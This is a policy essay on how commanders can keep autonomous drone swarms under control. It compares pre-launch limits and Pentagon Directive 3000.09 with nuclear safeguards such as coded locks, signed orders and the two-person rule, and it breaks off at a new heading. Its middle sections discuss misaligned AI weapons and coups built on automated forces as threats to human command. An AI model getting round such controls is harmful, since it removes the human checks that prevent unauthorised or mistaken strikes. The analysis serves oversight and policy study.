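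A commander may also restrict a swarm to places with few civilians. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but he rejects them for close combat on the ground. He writes that a figure in a second-storey window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, and he acknowledges that people also make mistakes. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same target, so he authorised fire, but the platoon engaged the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

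Where civilians are nearby, a commander can set conditions on strikes instead of banning them. In Petraeus and Flanagan's example, drones may strike armoured vehicles moving in a defined corridor but need human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. When jamming prevents an answer to a confirmation request, this rule protects the hospital only if the drones must hold fire. The rule also covers only hospitals on the map, so it would not protect a clinic that opened in a basement the day before.

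These limits are of little use to officers who do not understand them. Petraeus and Flanagan complained in March 2026 that the United States had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations, that no major command was responsible for writing one, and that military schools did not systematically teach officers to command such systems. Part of this criticism is now out of date. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and new career paths for its specialists (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) adds that the command should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The mission statement quoted in that article is about building large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly and does not mention how officers should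 set limits on them.

### How Aegis encodes a captain's limits

For decades, navies have let commanders write limits into weapons. Aegis, the American ship-defence system that Verbruggen contrasted with Patriot, links a ship's radar to its missiles through if-then rules that sailors call doctrine statements. The "if" part describes a radar track by features such as speed, height, direction, distance and whether the object answers a friend-or-foe signal. The "then" part sets the system's response to a match, which may be to alert the crew, prepare a shot for someone to approve, or fire.

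In a hypothetical case, a captain who expects sea-skimming missiles from the north might approve a rule that lets the system fire at anything approaching the ship from that direction below 100 metres and faster than an airliner. Firing at anything else would still need a human decision. Near a busy airport, the captain could narrow the rule or switch it off. The crew can prepare and check several such rules before a mission and activate the ones that fit. They can also prevent firing separately with the physical key.

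The captain therefore judges a class of future events in advance, and the machine applies that judgment to each case. Petraeus and Flanagan want the same division of labour for swarms. This arrangement counters the claim that nobody can control a weapon without approving each shot, and it lets someone who knows the local situation choose the important settings.

However, Aegis has an easier task than an attacking swarm. Threats come to the ship, and very few civilian objects fly low and fast straight at a destroyer. The crew watches from on board, so there is no radio link between them and the firing key for an enemy to jam. A swarm searches for targets in places its commander cannot see, among objects that may resemble them. Aegis shows that people can write a captain's intentions into rules, but it is much weaker evidence that the rules will work on a road or in a village.

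### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has made much of this position policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. The definition covers both weapons that an operator can override (human on the loop) and weapons that no one can override (human out of the loop).

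The directive requires designers to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person in the loop, and its glossary does not define "appropriate". Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon office that oversaw the rewrite, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. A former official from that office recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon thought the earlier version banned autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them.

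The most important rule for a swarm is that the weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator. Testing must be realistic, assume an enemy who adapts, and include analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment over the weapon, and lawyers must review whether its intended acquisition is consistent with the law of war.

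Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment can send the weapon back through both reviews.

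Some weapons do not need this senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems, such as Aegis, that defend bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and similar objects. Another covers supervised systems that protect deployed drones, so part of a swarm's own defences might qualify. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and the vagueness of key terms. Congress later passed a provision on notification when the department grants a waiver, which the AGORA database of AI laws lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

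Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the reviews are strict enough to stop bad weapons or are a formality that stops none. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon gave no clear answer to months of questions about how it was carrying out the reviews.

### Whether the directive has changed

The Pentagon did not reissue the directive in 2025. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update.

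By then pressure to loosen it was growing. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon memo on AI from January "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. This is uncertain, since a memo on AI adoption is not a new edition of the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes that month's order more mildly, as implying that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

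On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) formally gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. No new text appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the two-stage senior review as current practice on 23 September.

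The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and requires all AI adopted for national security to be "steerable" and "controllable", but it does not set out how the new directive should address human judgment. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A commander can steer a swarm before launch, but a swarm that has lost its link would seem not to be controllable, however careful its orders were. If the Pentagon applied the definition literally, limits set before launch would not be enough.

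Haste could weaken the process even if the wording stays the same. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. Wood and Hamilton describe a more lasting problem. Armies have good reason to retrain recognition software on new data from the front, but testing a new version can take longer than producing the next one, and small changes in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review happens during development.

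This problem is particularly awkward for Petraeus and Flanagan because they admire Ukraine for updating its drone software every two weeks, but also want commanders to rely on precisely bounded software. A commander who sets limits before launch needs to know that the latest update did not change what the drones recognise as a tank.

### An order for fifty drones

In a hypothetical mission, aircraft are due to cross enemy territory shortly before dawn, and mobile radars threaten them. A commander has fifty drones, thirty with only sensors and twenty with warheads. The staff have studied the area overnight and found one clinic and no other sign of civilians.

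| Matter | What the commander decides before launch | What the software decides afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | One model of military radar vehicle | Whether an object is that model |
| Area | A box of 6 by 4 kilometres, excluding 500 metres around the clinic | Who searches where, and by which route |
| Time | 04:30 to 04:50, when the aircraft will have passed | The moment of each strike |
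| Amount of force | Twenty warheads, each fit to destroy one vehicle | Which armed drone attacks which vehicle |
| Civilians | No strike if a person or unidentified vehicle is within 100 metres of the target | Whether anyone is within 100 metres |
| Lost link | Continue until 04:50, then fly to a recovery point | Whether the link has failed |
| Doubt | Hold fire unless two drones, viewing from different angles, identify the target | Whether both have done so |

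The commander's column contains nearly all the value judgments, including that protecting the aircraft is worth the remaining risk to people in the box, that 100 metres is a wide enough margin for these warheads, and that the mission should go on if communications fail. The software's column contains mostly questions of fact. Writing a good order largely means moving judgments from the software's column to the commander's, until the machine only has to recognise things and follow the rules.

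Lives still depend on recognition, though, because the 100-metre rule works only if the drones can detect a person asleep under a tarpaulin. The commander cannot check whether they can at 04:41, so the drones have to be tested beforehand at night, in similar terrain, with people hidden as they would be in war.

Small changes in wording would alter the order's status under Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. If scouts had found six radar vehicles in an orchard and the commander had ordered the swarm to destroy those six, the swarm would be semi-autonomous in that use. An order to destroy any radar of that model in the box makes it an autonomous weapon, and because it is attacking rather than defending,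 it would need both senior reviews or a waiver.

The drones and the strikes might be identical in the two cases. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, makes the related point that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons semi-autonomous when they could already act autonomously. The distinction still makes some sense, because a person has looked at evidence about six actual vehicles and their surroundings in the orchard case, while nobody has done so in the box case.

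Even the left-hand column may contain less human judgment than it seems to. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as part of the weapon. If such software had suggested the box, found the clinic and recommended the 100 metres, and a tired officer had accepted all three, the officer would have signed an order that reflected little human thought.

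### When the facts change after launch

The main objection to this position is that an attack that was proportionate at launch can become disproportionate while the swarm is in the air. A bus might break down beside a radar, which raises the expected harm to civilians, or the air raid might be called off at 04:35, which greatly reduces the expected military advantage of destroying the radars. Article 57 obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, but once jamming has cut the link, no one who could recognize this would be able to stop the attack.

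Defenders reply that commanders have always acted on information that is somewhat out of date, and that they can keep it more current by making missions shorter and smaller. As a rough illustration, suppose that civilian vehicles enter the box at random, on average one an hour. The chance that at least one has entered since the staff last looked is 1 − e^(−t), where t is the time in hours. After an hour it is 63 per cent, and after twenty minutes 28 per cent. If the commander also shrinks the box to a quarter of its size, and a quarter as many vehicles enter it, the chance after twenty minutes falls to 8 per cent. Most of those vehicles would never come near a radar, so the risk of hitting one is lower still.

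The calculation makes the reply look stronger than it is, because it assumes that vehicles arrive independently of each other and of the fighting. People flee in groups, and the first explosion may send them onto the road. A short mission also does not help people who were there from the start but whom the staff missed.

A second reply is that the swarm does not have to judge proportionality. The 100-metre rule replaces that judgment with a cautious test of fact: if anyone is close, the swarm holds fire. This rules out some lawful attacks in order to avoid unlawful ones, which is worthwhile for radars before dawn. In a city, however, the swarm would hardly ever fire, and an enemy who learned the rule could protect every radar by parking it beside a block of flats. The commander would then be under pressure to shrink the margin or let software estimate acceptable losses, and the original objection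 would apply in full. The rule also does not help with the cancelled air raid, which changed the target's value but not its surroundings. Only the time limit helps in that case, by ending the attacks at 04:50.

Both replies seem sound for a narrow class of missions, those that briefly search a small, recently observed area for objects that are military by nature. They are weaker for longer, larger missions, and Petraeus and Flanagan want autonomous formations partly because they could keep up an offensive while jamming cuts links across entire sectors. An army that accepted the limits would give up some of that advantage, and a losing army would be tempted to relax them.

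It could also relax them without appearing to. If someone studies the area again before each of three consecutive twenty-minute missions, the commander's information stays less than twenty minutes old. If the staff only renew the order, the chance that a civilian vehicle has entered unnoticed is back to 63 per cent by the end of the third mission, even though each mission stayed within the time limit.

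## The case for borrowing safeguards from nuclear command

Limits set before launch offer little protection if the wrong person sets them. An order for fifty drones can specify the area, hour and target precisely and still come from a hacker or a general attempting a coup. Analysts who look to nuclear command and control worry mainly about such unauthorized orders. Nuclear states have spent decades making sure that a few people can order enormous destruction and nobody else can, but they have done less to prevent those few from ordering it wrongly.

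### Why a drone army resembles a nuclear force

Stefan Torges makes the comparison most fully in *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. He begins with how an army carries out an order. An order such as "Take and hold this island" passes down through layers of officers, who break it into smaller orders until somebody steers a particular ship to particular coordinates. The system works because nearly everyone obeys. But each person can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. A corrupted order therefore has to get past many people before an army carries it out.

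Automation removes the people in the chain of command who might hesitate over an order, starting at the bottom. The US Air Force is developing drones to fly alongside a crewed fighter in place of human wingmen. One level up, a lead drone can take an order to suppress the air defences in a sector and plan the individual attacks itself. An army could in principle repeat this at every level until one person commands a fully automated force, and anyone who seized that position would control all of it.

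Torges names three possible threats: an outside enemy who hacks in, an insider who stages a coup, and the AI systems themselves, which might make catastrophic mistakes or be misaligned, pursuing aims their owners never intended. He thinks the risk grows long before the extreme case, because a handful of command posts is much easier to compromise than a thousand.

Amodei raises a similar worry in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He fears that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a small group could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He points out that today's autocrats still need people willing to carry out their orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that a powerful head of state could press for military AI that puts his own commands first, whatever the law nominally requires.

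Amodei does not want democracies to give up such weapons, which he thinks they may need against autocracies. His company supplies AI to American defence agencies. He uses the button only as a metaphor in his essay. He asks for more oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive, but leaves the design open, whereas Torges borrows from nuclear practice in detail.

The argument somewhat overstates how much human soldiers restrain their leaders. Soldiers have carried out many massacres on orders, and Torges calls their room for independent judgment marginal. It restrains leaders mostly because a coup needs the cooperation of so many soldiers. The argument also concerns a decisive share of a country's forces, and fifty drones hunting radars fall far short of that. Nuclear safeguards would guard against hijacking and runaway attacks in one small swarm, but in an army made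 of swarms they would have to replace the reluctance of soldiers, which is a much more demanding role.

Torges sorts the nuclear safeguards into three kinds. Integrity of command ensures that a force acts only on genuine orders. Containment limits the damage that one compromised command post can do. Soundness of command checks whether the people at the top have given an acceptable order.

### Integrity of command: locks and signed orders

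Around 1960, American inspectors visiting air bases in Germany and Turkey found allied planes on the runway carrying American nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible American control was a young sentry with a carbine. One sentry told the visitors he would shoot the pilot if the plane suddenly took off, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

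Permissive action links gave the United States a better safeguard against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons than the sentry. The first were combination locks with three or four digits. Later versions take codes of six or twelve digits, disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses, and are buried so deep inside it that trying to bypass them ruins it. According to DoD's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of the Pentagon's weapon safety manual, the lock is meant to delay unauthorised people and make authorised use easy. Other safeguards supplement the lock. Intercontinental missiles need a separate code before launch, some warheads have a command that disables critical components, and crews may store vital parts elsewhere until they receive an Emergency Action Message, the coded order to use the weapons.

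A drone could carry a similar lock between its computer and its detonator, and a digital signature is the natural way to open it. The commander's equipment signs each order with a secret key, and each drone holds only a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. Enemies will recover crashed drones, but they can't use the public key to forge orders. If every drone stored the same secret password instead, one wreck could let them forge orders to the whole swarm. Each order also needs a serial number and an expiry time, or the enemy could record an order to attack and broadcast it again days later. None of this is expensive, since the chip in a bank card does comparable work.

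The lock should be a separate circuit, because a faulty or malicious update could bypass a lock built into the drone's flight software. Nuclear weapon designers similarly isolate the firing circuits behind barriers that open only to particular signals.

Some of the protection that locks give nuclear weapons does not carry over to drones. The material in a locked nuclear weapon is very hard for a thief to rebuild into a bomb, but a thief with a locked drone can take out the explosive and wire it to a new detonator. So while the lock is good at preventing an enemy from turning a swarm around in flight, it does little to stop thieves from using the warheads.

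These safeguards leave a larger gap once a swarm is unlocked, because the swarm, unlike a nuclear missile, must still find its targets. A genuine order can therefore still end in a strike on a bus. The order may also rest on bad advice. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on software that recommends actions to commanders, warns of misidentified targets and unintended escalation even where a human remains formally in control. A signature proves who sent an order, but not that the sender had an accurate picture of the battlefield.

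### When the code cannot get through

Nuclear forces quantify positive control. Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines an instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. The instruction defines a reliability figure as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. Applying the same measure to a swarm under jamming shows the always/never problem clearly.

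The table compares three rules for the code that unlocks armed drones, using an example in which jamming has cut the links to sixty of a hundred drones.

| Rule for the code | Drones that can attack | Drones the commander can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A live code for every attack | 40 | All 100, since the 60 without a link cannot attack |
| A code loaded before launch | 100 | 40 |
| A code that lapses after ten minutes without renewal | 100 for ten minutes, then 40 | 40 at once, all 100 after ten minutes |

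The first two rules put numbers on the choice between negative and positive control. The expiring code lets the commander choose a compromise between them, but it does not remove the conflict. If the code lasts ten minutes, isolated drones can fight through jamming for that long, but a mistaken attack can also continue for ten minutes beyond recall. Any extension lengthens both periods. A code that lasts as long as the mission amounts to the time limit a careful commander would have set anyway, except that a lock the flight software cannot override now enforces it.

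Better communications can make a swarm both readier to fight and easier to recall. If 60 drones in a swarm of 100 lose contact with headquarters, many may still be within reach of a neighbour. They can safely accept a signed order from that neighbour, because a relay cannot alter the order without invalidating the signature. If 45 of the 60 get their codes this way, 85 drones can fight, and the commander can recall the same 85. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted early nuclear locks on the ground that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. That is a fair objection to a lock, but a sturdier radio network can increase both. The benefit depends on how the swarm coordinates. Drones that only watch their neighbours are the least disrupted by jamming, but they have no channel for passing on the code.

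ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes the same problem in policy. ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions, but it accepts that autonomy is especially valuable where communications fail. If that minimum required a code sent live for every attack, the drones would be least usable in those places.

Nuclear planners faced this problem long ago with submarines. A missile submarine survives by staying deep and quiet, and an enemy's first strike might destroy the transmitters on shore. For decades the US Navy kept permissive action links off its submarine missiles, partly because messages might not get through, and only later added a system that requires a code from outside the submarine. British crews have always been able to fire their Trident missiles without such a code. Each British submarine also carries a sealed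 letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed, which is a form of pre-delegation. Britain has accepted a weaker technical barrier against unauthorised use so that its missiles can still be fired after the government and its communications have been destroyed.

The British case is a weak precedent for loading a swarm's codes before launch. Britain trusts forces with far worse weapons while they are out of contact, but it relies on the crew. Several officers have to authenticate an order and perform separate steps, many more sailors have to help, and any of them can refuse. They can also spend hours or days establishing that London has been destroyed before anyone opens the letter. A drone has no crew and perhaps half an hour of battery. The British case shows that a state can do without a live code if people stand between the order and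 the weapon, and a fully autonomous swarm removes those people.

### Containment: limiting what one command post can reach

Nuclear forces are divided so that no single crew controls more than a small part of them. An American squadron of Minuteman missiles has fifty missiles and five underground launch centres. A launch normally requires commands from two centres, and the others can block it. A submarine captain can fire only the missiles on that submarine. Coded locks also let commanders unlock one group of weapons while keeping the rest locked. Spreading the force across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles makes it unlikely that one technical flaw will affect all of it.

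An army could divide a thousand drones into ten groups of a hundred, each with its own key and command post. Suppose each key has a 1 per cent chance of falling into enemy hands during a campaign. With a single key for the whole force, the chance of losing all thousand drones is 1 per cent. With ten independent keys, the chance of losing at least one group rises to 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 per cent, but the chance of losing half the force or more falls to about one in 40 million. The average loss is ten drones in both cases. Dividing the force therefore makes small losses more likely and catastrophic ones much rarer, which is worthwhile if the army could survive losing a hundred drones but not a thousand.

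The figure of one in 40 million holds only if the ten groups are independent. If they all run the same software, one flaw can expose all of them to attack, and the chance of total loss rises back towards 1 per cent. Torges includes avoiding a shared vulnerability in his idea of containment. But several different programs would need several rounds of testing for every update, and armies at war want to update their drones every few weeks. Using different programs could also raise the price of a swarm, which is low largely because the units are identical.

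Containment also conflicts with the reasons for having a swarm. Groups that share what they see fight better, but a false sighting can travel over the same links, so an enemy who cannot command another group may still deceive it. Overwhelming an air-defence battery may also take all thousand drones at once, which requires ten valid orders to arrive together. Somebody will propose a master key to save time, which would defeat the purpose of separating the groups.

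Physical limits are harder to defeat than software limits, because a hacker cannot extend the range of a drone whose battery can carry it only thirty kilometres, or give it a second warhead. A government worried about a coup could keep only a few long-range drones and base the short-range ones far from the capital. This safeguard has no equivalent for nuclear weapons, since one missile can reach another continent.

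### Soundness of command: a second person or a refusal

The best-known nuclear check is the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the means to launch one. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers separately compare an incoming order with sealed codes, then turn their keys at the same moment. The key switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

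The two-person rule stops a lone officer who has gone mad or changed sides. It does much less to stop a bad order from above, because the two officers check only whether the order is authentic. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

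Nuclear command often doesn't require a second person at the very top. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* quotes US doctrine, which defines nuclear command and control as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Both countries would therefore be awkward models for anyone who fears one person controlling a drone army, since each already gives one person authority over its nuclear forces.

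NATO's arrangement for American bombs on allied aircraft divides authority more fully. As DoD described it in 1996, NATO commanders send the mission order to the allied unit that will fly the weapon, while American commanders send a separate order to the American unit that guards it. The guards hand over the bomb only after valid orders have come through both channels, so neither government can use the weapon alone.

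A swarm could have the same division, with one headquarters holding the key to flight and another body holding the key to the warheads. Cryptographers can also split a signing key among, say, five officials, so that any three of them, but no fewer, can sign an order together. If Amodei is right that other branches of government should have a role, a legislature or a court could hold one share of the key.

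Requiring two officers to approve a decision suits choices that are rare and allow some time, such as releasing a very large swarm, enlarging its area, or using it on the country's own territory. It would be too slow for individual engagements, since a swarm might begin dozens within a few minutes. A second signature also adds little if both officers are looking at the same recommendation from the same software, so they would need separate sources of information, or at least separate staffs.

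Torges also mentions allowing refusal further down the chain on narrow grounds such as legality. In an automated force, this would have to be built into the software. Simple grounds might work. For example, a lock could stay shut anywhere inside the national border unless a court had also signed. This check would need little more than the drone's position, though an enemy or a determined insider might falsify the satellite signal. Judging whether a strike is lawful would be harder, because it brings back the problem of telling fighters from civilians.

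A soldier who refuses an unlawful order protects everyone else, but there is also a reason to keep a weapon's grounds for refusal narrow. To an observer, a weapon with wide discretion to disobey would look much like the misaligned system on Torges's list of threats. Wide discretion would make a coup harder, but it would also make a malfunction harder to stop.

Whoever controls a swarm's software updates can delete any rule governing its use. A president who needs three signatures to release a swarm could avoid that requirement if a single loyal engineer can change the swarm's program. Updates would have to pass a test at least as strict as the one for the largest attack the swarm can make. Nuclear weapons pose this problem much less, because their locks are hardware and their targets do not depend on a recognition program that goes out of date.

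### Which safeguards commanders will accept

Torges expects leaders to accept two of the three kinds of safeguard much more readily than the third. Integrity of command and containment protect against hackers and misaligned systems. They also protect the commander's own hold on the force, so commanders have good reason to adopt them. Torges thinks leaders often resist soundness of command because it restricts the commander, who usually has to consent to the restriction.

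The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports the claim that commanders will welcome safeguards such as signed orders and coded locks. The American military opposed permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, for years. Officers accepted the locks once they saw that they could spread weapons across many sites in a crisis without losing control of them. Even then, the Air Force reportedly set the unlock code at its missile silos to eight zeros.

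A safeguard's value to a commander depends on the commander's rank. A coded lock strengthens the president, who holds the code, but for the officer beside the weapon it is one more thing that can fail when the order comes. The same would be true of swarms. A defence minister will like the live code, while a brigade commander with sixty silent drones overhead will ask for codes that last all day and will probably find ten separate keys a nuisance. Torges's distinction holds best for the person at the top, and safeguards of the first two kinds may still erode at lower ranks.

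His point about soundness is the stronger one, and it makes timing important. A legislature can demand a share of the key while it is still paying for the drones and the leader still needs soldiers. Once the leader can use a large force without anyone's cooperation, the legislature has little left to bargain with. NATO's double channel exists because the United States owned the bombs and could refuse to station them on any other terms. A country that exports swarms would have similar leverage and could keep the warhead key, but a buyer might well refuse to depend on its supplier to send a signature in the middle of a war.

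## The case that the nuclear comparison misleads

A drone can carry a coded lock and check a signature, much as a nuclear weapon can. Critics of the comparison can accept this but object that nuclear safeguards developed in a very unusual situation, in which nine states own weapons that nobody has used in war since 1945. They argue that armies will use swarms in almost the opposite situation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect states to invest in millions of drones, which they will struggle to manage without AI. They strongly oppose automating nuclear launch but think automated drones carry much smaller risks because they do much less damage.

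### Two situations, point by point

The number of weapons makes swarms harder to supervise than nuclear arsenals. Armed guards can watch over all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, but nobody can give that much attention to each of a million drones.

Frequency of use also weakens the comparison, although nuclear crews are busier than the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 suggests. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a US Senate report, counts the conference calls in which American command posts discussed their warning data from January 1979 to June 1980. There were 3,703 routine calls, almost seven a day. Another 147 concerned possible threats to North America, and four brought in more senior officers. No one ever convened the highest-level conference, which includes the president. Nuclear crews therefore also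 make judgments every day, but nearly always without any action following, whereas a swarm's routine judgments lead to explosions.

The two cases are closer in the time available to decide. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command, puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, and that of missiles fired from submarines at only minutes. Checking the data takes up part of that time. In a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defence secretary, put the president's time to order retaliation at three to seven minutes. In other crises, according to the Arms Control Association, leaders may have days or weeks. A swarm's commander can often take hours to decide on a launch, but the strikes that follow may each take seconds. A president under attack faces the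 worse decision, but swarms are still harder to supervise because they routinely act in haste, which a president rarely has to do.

An American president alone can order a nuclear strike, while captains and lieutenants would launch most swarms. Carelessness is harder to prevent with swarms, because it is hard to hold hundreds of tired junior officers to one standard. But a colonel can overrule a careless lieutenant, and nobody has the authority to overrule the president, so it is harder to guard against a reckless leader with nuclear weapons.

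Commanders can lose contact with a swarm more easily than with nuclear forces. American nuclear orders travel by several hardened routes at once, including satellites and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines. Small drones have little power or room for radios, and Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, adds that their messages to each other may compete with the operator's for bandwidth. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that a swarm should use bandwidth when it is available and decide locally when it is not, which treats lost contact as an ordinary event. After launch, however, a swarm can be easier to control than a missile. A commander can recall a swarm that still has a link, as with a bomber, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

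Swarms are harder to supervise than nuclear weapons because of their cost and how widely they can spread, although killing with drones is not obviously cheap. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, cite an estimate that small killer drones might cost $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. One Minuteman missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million and could kill far more. But a nuclear programme also needs uranium or plutonium, which governments control closely, while drones need motors, batteries and chips. Many more states and armed groups can therefore own swarms, and each may choose its own safeguards or none.

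The clearest reason nuclear weapons are harder to supervise is that one error can do so much harm that supervisors have to prevent even the first. A mistaken drone strike might destroy a bus, whereas Maas and his co-authors give at least 140,000 deaths for Hiroshima and 74,000 for Nagasaki, from bombs that would now count as small.

Outsiders can count nuclear weapons more easily than drones. Satellites can see silos and bombers, and American and Russian inspectors used to visit each other's bases under the New START treaty, which has since expired. Drones fit in a warehouse, and software makes them a swarm. Verbruggen points out that most arms control treaties limit individual weapons, whereas the harm from a swarm comes from the group. The degree of automation is hidden in both cases, though. Counting missiles does not reveal how a state would decide to fire them, and Schwartz and Horowitz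 think a ban on automated nuclear launch would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to verify.

Swarms do worse on most of these points, but the size of a single nuclear error could outweigh all the other points.

### One wrong attack in 10,000

The strongest reason to think swarms are harder to control than nuclear weapons is that nuclear control covers one rare decision by a head of state, while swarm control must cover many routine decisions by junior officers and software. With so many decisions, a low error rate helps less than one would expect.

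Suppose a swarm's software picks a wrong target once in 10,000 attacks, which would be very good performance. An army that makes 10,000 attacks a day would then hit about one wrong target a day, or 365 a year. If the errors are independent, fewer than one week in a thousand would pass without an error. To reduce this to one wrong target a year, the army would need an error rate of one in 3.65 million.

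In nuclear warning, the 147 conferences on possible threats come to 98 a year. At the same error rate of one in 10,000, crews would mistake such an event for a real attack about once a century, compared with one mistake a day in the first case, though even once a century may be intolerable.

Another article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch, modelled on the regulation of civil nuclear power. A similar standard for swarms would have to limit wrong strikes per day or per campaign, so that a faster campaign required more accurate weapons. If it limited errors per attack, an army could meet it and still double the number of wrong strikes by doubling its attacks.

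However, the contrast between one decision and thousands depends partly on what counts as a decision. On the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI*, former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi imagined a president approving a plan once, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would hit its targets without further approval. The president's order then corresponds to the launch of a swarm, not to each strike. If each swarm has a hundred single-use drones, 10,000 attacks a day need only a hundred launch orders, which a large army could examine properly. But the army would still hit one wrong target a day, because in this example the mistakes happen when the drones recognise targets after launch.

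Human control also gives up more military advantage with swarms than with nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, another former official on the podcast, argued that keeping the first nuclear decision with the president has little downside beyond a few very stressful minutes, and that automating it would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. He thought later decisions in a nuclear war would inevitably be delegated, and he saw no comparably clear line for conventional weapons, where autonomy brings large military advantages. The US and Chinese pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence that either country would accept a similar rule for drones.

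### Errors that an army can survive and study

The opposite argument starts from how much harm each mistake does. Suppose each wrong drone strike kills five people. One such strike a day would kill 1,825 people a year, and it would take about 77 years to kill as many as the Hiroshima bomb. A nuclear force with a 1.3 per cent chance each year of killing that many people by accident would be equally deadly on average. A force that makes mistakes daily can therefore be less dangerous than one that has made none so far, though this does not make the drone strikes acceptable.

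A smaller error also leaves people time to react. After a mistaken strike, a commander can ground the remaining drones, and engineers can look for the fault. A mistaken nuclear launch may bring retaliation within half an hour.

Frequent use also provides data on failures. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that there are fortunately few data on failures of nuclear early warning, so anyone training AI for the task would have to simulate many of them. An army making 10,000 attacks a day would have plenty. If a software update doubled its error rate, the army would record about sixty wrong strikes in a month instead of thirty, a difference too large to blame on chance. Even a small trial can be informative. Verbruggen reports that in December 2020 the US military tested two weapons that chose from a playbook of tactics,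 and they bombed the wrong target.

The argument has two weak points. First, an army can learn only from the errors it finds. To find them it must establish what each strike hit, often behind enemy lines, and officers may prefer to record a dead farmer as a fighter. Second, the arithmetic is based on errors being evenly spread. An average of one wrong attack a day could also mean none for ninety-nine days and then a hundred in one afternoon, after a faulty update has reached every drone. By the time anyone noticed, it would be too late to stop the attacks. The claim that swarm errors are small and correctable therefore holds only when the errors are independent of each other.

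### False alarms in nuclear warning

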